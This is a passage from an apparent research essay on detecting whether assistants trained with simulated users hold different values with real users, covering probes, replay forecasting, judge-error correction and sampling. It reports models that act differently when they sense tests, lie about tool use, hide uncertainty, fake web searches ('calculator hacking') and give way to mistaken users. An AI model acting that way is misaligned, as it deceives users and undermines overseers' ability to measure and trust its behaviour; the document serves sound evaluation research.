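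A probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. In the example with a and b, the probe suggests that k isn't zero but doesn't measure how large it is.

### From recognition to learned values

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that as RL made o3 more inclined to follow graders, o3 also reasoned about them more. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found that RL could widen the difference between a model's behaviour with and without a cue that was present in every training episode. However, a control model without the traits they had deliberately instilled showed no such difference in two of three environments. Neither study trained an assistant on conversations with simulated users and then tested whether it behaved differently with real ones.

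An experiment could test this using factual questions with known answers, where the user disputes what the assistant says. Researchers would train three copies of one assistant with reinforcement learning, using a judge that has the correct answers and rewards the assistant for keeping right answers and abandoning wrong ones. The first copy would train with a role-playing simulator. The second would train with the same simulator, but another model would rewrite each of its messages in the style of a real user without changing the content or timing of any objection. The third would train on both styles in equal proportion.

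Before training, the researchers would fit a probe to distinguish simulated users from real ones based on the assistant's internal activity, using other conversations matched for topic and length. If the probe still classified the rewritten messages as simulated, the rewriting would have failed and the second copy would not be a useful comparison.

The test would use prefixes from real conversations in which the user objects to a correct answer, each in its original wording and in the simulator's style. If H is the share of correct answers the assistant keeps, then

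dependence = (H_sim after − H_sim before) − (H_real after − H_real before)

Suppose the assistant keeps 50% of its correct answers in both styles before training, then 95% in the simulator's style and 70% in the original wording afterwards. Those are gains of 45 and 20 percentage points, so the dependence is the difference, 25 points. If the copy trained with rewritten messages showed much less dependence, the style of the training users would be responsible. The researchers would also need prefixes with justified objections, to rule out the possibility that the assistant had only become stubborn.

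Such a gap would still not show that the assistant was responding to the signal the probe had found. To check, the researchers could weaken or strengthen that signal inside the assistant without changing the text, much as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests. The learned candour would depend on the signal if weakening it made the assistant give in more often to users who write like the simulator, and strengthening it made the assistant hold firm more often with real users. As a control, the researchers could make changes of the same size to randomly chosen parts of the assistant's internal activity.

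The signal might represent long, polite messages rather than the idea of a simulated user, but real users would get the less candid assistant either way. In the first case, the third copy would be the most useful, because it would show whether training on both styles is enough to close the gap. About 2,500 prefixes would usually reveal a five-point dependence, but each copy would need several training runs to rule out luck.

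## How can a difference in values be detected?

A developer who has trained an assistant with simulated users needs to know whether its values are different with real users. No known study has done this whole check, but researchers have tested most of its steps on real conversations. Their results are direct evidence of how released models behave, but they don't isolate the effect of simulated users, because none of the studies compared models trained with different users.

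The parts fit together into a procedure with five steps:

1. Choose the values to track and write a measure for each before looking at any results.
2. Apply the same measures, with the same judge, to simulated and real conversations.
3. Replay prefixes from real conversations with the model from before the training and the model from after it.
4. Compare the two models separately for each kind of user.
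5. Measure again after release and check the predictions.

In step 3 both models answer the same messages, so a consistent difference between their replies comes from the training. The cause could be the simulated users or the judge that supplied the rewards. To attribute the difference to the simulated users, the developer needs a third model, trained with the same judge on real conversations.

### Writing the measures

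A question such as "Is the assistant honest?" leaves too much to the judge's discretion. When a conversation prefix ends with the user rejecting a correct answer, the judge could instead decide whether the next reply keeps the answer, abandons it or avoids the issue. If the user insists that 1900 was a leap year, a reply that begins "You're right, my apologies" abandons the answer, however polite the rest of it is. Cases in which the user's objection is justified need a separate measure.

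The judge also needs the option to answer that a question doesn't apply. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will always find one, however small. The results then overstate how often problems occur. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford team's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading categories.

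Testing the questions on public data doesn't always reveal such faults. The outside teams first tested theirs on WildChat, where they could read the conversations. Anthropic reports that some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which is less casual. A measure can also give misleading results on one kind of request. OpenAI traced GPT-5.5's low score on hateful content to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

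### Values in real conversations

A developer who doesn't know which values to track can start with those an assistant expresses in real conversations. For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues took a random sample of 700,000 conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans during one week of February 2025. They used a language model to remove conversations that mainly called for facts, which left 308,210. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each of these and listed the values the assistant had expressed, describing each value in one to four words.

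The researchers defined a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a reply, such as human wellbeing or factual accuracy, whether or not the assistant states it. If a user complained about a job that didn't suit them and the assistant suggested reshaping the role, that could count as valuing personal agency.

This produced 3,307 different labels. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%, while most labels were very rare. Many depended on the task. Requests for relationship advice brought out "healthy boundaries", and questions about disputed historical events brought out "historical accuracy". To find such links, Huang and colleagues compared the number of conversations with both a value and a task, O, with the number expected if the two were unrelated, E:

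r = (O − E) / √(E(1 − p)(1 − q))

Here p is the share of all conversations that show the value, and q is the share that involve the task. Suppose that out of 10,000 conversations, 100 show healthy boundaries (p = 0.01) and 500 are about relationships (q = 0.05). If the two were unrelated, about 5 conversations would have both. If 40 have both, r is 35 / √(5 × 0.99 × 0.95), or about 16, well above the study's threshold of 4.33.

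A developer could use the same formula with "simulated" and "real" in place of the tasks, to see which values appear more often with one kind of user. But r grows with the sample size. With ten times as many conversations in the same proportions, it would be 51, although the link would be no stronger, so the developer should also report the plain percentages.

The values Claude expressed also varied with the user's. It tended to express authenticity when the user did, and to respond to deception with honesty and ethical integrity. It supported users' stated values in about 43% of conversations, redirected them in 6.6% and resisted them in 5.4%. When a user expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one about 20% of the time if it was being supportive, compared with 1.2% if it was strongly resisting. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this mirroring is appropriate or sycophantic. It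 can't be determined from their labels, which don't record who expressed the value first or whether the user was right.

Six reviewers checked the method on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They accepted the assistant's value labels in 98.8% of cases and the labels for support or resistance in 90%. These rates are reassuring, but the reviewers were checking labels they had already seen, and the study didn't measure how much they agreed with one another. They also noticed that when a user asked for a prayer, the model might list religious devotion as one of the assistant's values.

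A comparison between models shows why step 3 is necessary. Claude 3 Opus strongly resisted users' values in 9.5% of conversations, compared with 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But in creative writing, Opus did so less often (7.9%) than 3.7 Sonnet (10.5%) or the main sample (9.4%), which was mostly 3.5 Sonnet. In software development, Opus never did. People who chose Opus used it for different things, especially academic papers and stories, so its overall figure may reflect their requests more than the model's firmness. A developer who compares this year's traffic with last year's faces the same problem.

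### Labelling simulated and real conversations alike

Using one judge for both kinds of conversation is necessary but may not be enough, because the judge's mistakes can depend on how the user writes. Suppose a judge catches 90% of the replies that wrongly give way and also flags 1% of the good ones. If the true rate is 0.5%, the judge reports

0.90 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 99.5% ≈ 1.4%

If 0.5% of replies are bad and the judge wrongly flags 1% of good ones, more than two thirds of the flagged replies are false alarms. If the true rate doubles to 1%, the reported rate rises only to about 1.9%, so a serious change looks small. If the long, courteous messages in simulated conversations lead the judge to flag 2% of good replies instead of 1%, the assistant will appear worse in those conversations even when it behaves identically.

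The remedy is to have people label a random sample from each source, including replies the judge did not flag. They can then estimate the judge's hit rate s and false-alarm rate f for each source and correct the reported rate:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

If 90% of the replies that show a behaviour are flagged, along with 1% of those that don't, a reported rate of 1.445% corrects to 0.5%. This correction is unreliable for very rare behaviour, because a small error in the false-positive rate can be larger than the behaviour's true rate. In that case, it is better to have people read every flagged reply.

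### Forecasting behaviour by replay

Williams and colleagues used replay to forecast how often a new OpenAI model would misbehave after release, a method they call deployment simulation. They had the new model reply to prefixes drawn at random from recent ChatGPT conversations. An automated audit searched these replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5 then checked them for each of 20 known kinds, using fixed instructions, and the share it flagged was the forecast. After the release, GPT-5 used the same instructions to check the new model's real replies.

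The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models of the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
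|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Several of these 20 behaviours concern candour, but giving way to a mistaken user is not among them, so a developer would have to add a measure of it.

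Deployment simulation was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common if the change was large. For disallowed content, such as hate and extremism, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation got the direction right for 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's usual test, which consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, got 7 right (54%). When behaviours that the usual test doesn't cover are included, deployment simulation was right about 84% of the large changes.

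Thirteen cases is a small sample, and three of the usual test's six misses concern extremism. Its prompts on that topic drew no violations from any of the models, so it predicted no change. Without those three cases, the other test is right in 9 of 10 and the usual test in 7. When small changes in disallowed content also count, the figures are 20 and 16 out of 27.

Forecasting the rates themselves proved harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times. For a true rate of 10, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. They were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but their average score was slightly worse.

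That score measures how improbable each forecast made the observed number of cases, so common behaviours count most. Deployment simulation scored worse overall, but would have come out ahead without the missed rise in fabricated facts. Its deficit would have been about two and a half times as large without its success in forecasting lying about tools. The overall result therefore depends heavily on these two behaviours. Where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation had the smaller error in 8 of 11 cases. These are the changes a developer most needs to detect, and a forecast that assumes no change cannot detect them.

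The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched the web. The forecast rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast also predicted a decrease, but the behaviour became three times as common. An audit by replay would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared, so a method can find a new fault and still badly misjudge how common it will be later.

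Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 predictions before the model's release. They then improved the method and replaced the predictions six weeks later, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two further errors. One correction strengthened the usual test and the other the assumption of no change.

### Where the errors come from

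A forecast can go wrong because people write different things to the new model, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 had been released and also replayed its own conversations. If A is the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations, B the rate when GPT-5.4 replays its own, and C the rate in real use, then

A / C = (A / B) × (B / C)

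The ratio A/B shows the effect of using old conversations. B/C shows the effect of the artificial conditions, because B and C use the same model and conversations. Suppose A is 12, B is 6 and C is 9. The old conversations doubled the forecast and the artificial conditions cut it by a third. These errors partly cancel, so the final forecast is too high by a factor of only 1.33, which hides how large each error is.

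Most of the largest errors, including the error on calculator hacking, came mainly from the artificial conditions. If the conditions had been perfectly realistic, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a mismatch between their replay software and the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed the mismatch. Tool use remains difficult to reproduce because a web search or a file may not give the same result twice.

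These errors affect a comparison of one model before and after training less than they affect a forecast. If the conditions halve the rate for both versions, the ratio of the two rates is still correct. But the conditions may affect the two versions differently, as they would if training had changed how often the assistant uses a tool.

Replaying the same prefixes also makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose users reject a correct answer in 1,000 prefixes, and the old model keeps the answer in 700 of them and the new one in 660. If each model had answered a different set of prefixes, the difference of 40 would be 1.9 standard errors, which could be chance. With shared prefixes, only those where the models differ affect the comparison. If the new model dropped the answer in 90 cases where the old one kept it, and kept it in 50 where the old one dropped it, the standard error is about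 √(90 + 50), or 12, and the difference is 3.4 standard errors. Since replies are partly random, the old model should also answer every prefix twice, to measure how often it keeps the answer in one reply and drops it in the other.

OpenAI still uses replay to compare models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasts from OpenAI employees' programming sessions. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the new model produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol over more than 54,000 such tasks.

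### Replaying public conversations

Researchers without access to a company's logs can replay conversations from WildChat. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with those in ChatGPT. About 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Because the real rates differed by a factor of up to 10,000, this is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to detect a modest shift in one value. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. Using WildChat, they identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

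It was much weaker on the six behaviours most closely connected with agentic tasks, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work. Its errors on these were about 37 times as large as on the other behaviours. WildChat conversations contain few opportunities for such behaviour.

Companies also rarely let outsiders see a model's private reasoning. Hiding this reasoning from the judge raised the average error on misalignment only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error on concealed uncertainty. A judge can hardly tell that an assistant hid its doubts without knowing that it had any, so outsiders can't easily check for this kind of concealment.

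Sheahan and Carroll also compared models from four companies. They had 15 models answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For 11 of the models, they could compare the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an auditing tool that uses only synthetic conversations. The rank correlation was 0.973, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

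Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, gives an auditor a short description of a scenario. The auditor tries to bring out the behaviour being tested over several messages, and a judge then scores the transcript. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each tested every model on 181 scenarios, and three judges scored each conversation. The scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their size depends on how many scenarios invite a given behaviour. Anthropic has since transferred Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026).

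The agreement is surprising because Petri tests for rare, serious misconduct and WildChat contains everyday requests. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs how a model acts when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may largely reflect ordinary failings, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, in which case neither method provides much evidence about serious misconduct.

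The more cautious explanation seems more likely, since both rankings combine many behaviours into one number. Newer models also do better than older ones on most of Petri's measures, so any reasonable test might rank models of different generations in a similar order. Agreement between the rankings is therefore weak evidence that synthetic audits could distinguish two copies of one assistant that differ only in how they treat a mistaken user.

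Petri is still useful for this purpose, because an auditor can create as many mistaken users as the developer wants. But changing the scenarios can change what they measure. When Anthropic made them more realistic, several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. The transcripts suggested that some models missed the opportunity because it now came later and among more ordinary material. In audits of sycophancy, *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* found that more lifelike individual messages did not make whole conversations look more real, because the harmful scenarios and the unnatural course of the conversations still made them recognizable as tests. By contrast, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, made programming audits much more realistic without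 significantly changing how often models cheated.

### How many conversations, and whose

Finding no cases of a behaviour doesn't mean that it never happens. If its true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in 100,000 independent conversations is (1 − p)^100,000. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that remains plausible:

p ≈ 3 / 100,000 = 0.003%

At a rate of 3 in 100,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 3,000 cases daily. The calculation also assumes that the judge recognises every case.

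Williams and colleagues use almost the same figure, 0.00286%, but with a stricter requirement. They assumed their audit would detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. At a rate of 0.00286%, they would expect 20 cases, and the chance of fewer than ten is about 0.5%. If there were up to ten new kinds, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%. This requirement took seven times as much data as being fairly sure of seeing a single case.

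An average can also hide a large change that affects few people, as when an assistant learns to target susceptible users. For example, 2% of users might encounter a behaviour in 30% of their conversations, while everyone else encounters it in 0.5%.

| | Conversations | Expected cases if the group is affected | Expected cases if everyone has the 0.5% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected group | 20 | 6 | 0.1 |
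| Everyone else | 980 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Total | 1,000 | about 11 | 5 |

A developer who found 11 cases in one sample and 5 in another could easily attribute the difference to chance. Six cases among 20 conversations are much harder to explain that way, because at the ordinary rate the probability of that many is less than one in a billion.

This works only if the developer knows which group to look at. A developer who examines 100 groups will find several that look unusual by chance, so it is best to choose the main ones in advance, such as users who object, users in distress and users who write very little. The judge should assign users to groups from the prefix alone. If it is also given the reply, it may label a user vulnerable because the assistant treated him badly.

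Twenty conversations are also too few to measure a smaller effect. The developer can take 500 prefixes from the group and 500 from everyone else, then weight the results by the groups' real shares:

overall rate = 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.5% ≈ 1.1%

The sample is no larger, but it now contains about 150 cases from the affected group instead of 6. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for rare dangers, which their uniform sample would miss. Sampling one conversation per user also helps, because 50 conversations with one person provide much less information than conversations with 50 people.

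### What a single reply leaves out

Replay changes only the last reply. Everything before it comes from the old assistant and a user responding to it, so the new assistant never has to deal with the effects of its own earlier replies.

Imagine a user who suspects that his colleagues are plotting against him. Suppose the new assistant endorses the suspicion in 2% of replies if its previous reply didn't, but in 90% if its previous reply did, because the user is now more certain and the assistant tends to stay consistent. The old assistant never endorsed it. Replay then gives a rate of 2%, whichever message the developer starts from. In a live conversation the rate rises with each exchange:

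rate at reply n + 1 = 0.02 × (1 − rate at reply n) + 0.90 × rate at reply n

By the tenth reply it is 12%, six times the figure in the replay. These numbers are invented, but flattery and emotional dependence could plausibly build up this way.

Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. Their breakdown of the errors supports this result. GPT-5.4's conversations contain its own earlier replies, so A/B would include any influence those replies had built up over a conversation, along with changes in what people asked. That part of the error never exceeded a factor of about 2.5. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, and an assistant whose values had shifted in training might steer its conversations much further from the old ones.

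A developer can look for such effects by continuing the conversation after the new reply, but then something has to write the user's next message. Using a simulator brings back the simulation gap, though starting from a real conversation limits how much the simulator has to invent. Testing with several simulators not used in training would at least show whether the result depends on one of them. Long prefixes should also get extra weight, because about two thirds of the conversations in Sheahan and Carroll's sample had no more than two user messages, so a random draw contains few in which anything could have built up.

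### Checking after release

Only real use shows how people respond to the new assistant over a whole conversation. The developer should apply the same measures as before, with the same judge, to full conversations as well as single replies. The developer should also run a new audit to look for behaviour that nobody thought to measure.

Comparing a new assistant's behaviour with the old one's in the months before the release can mislead. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Updates to the models' standing instructions and seasonal changes in what people ask may each explain part of this variation. Randomly assigning users to the old or new assistant during the same weeks removes most of the problem, because both groups then contain similar mixtures of people and requests.

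Starting with a small random share of users also limits the harm if the replay missed something, but the share must be large enough to include enough people from the groups that matter. If 2% of users are in the group of interest, a trial with 10,000 people includes about 200 of them. If the problem affects 1% of that group, the developer would expect to see two cases but would have a 13% chance of seeing none.
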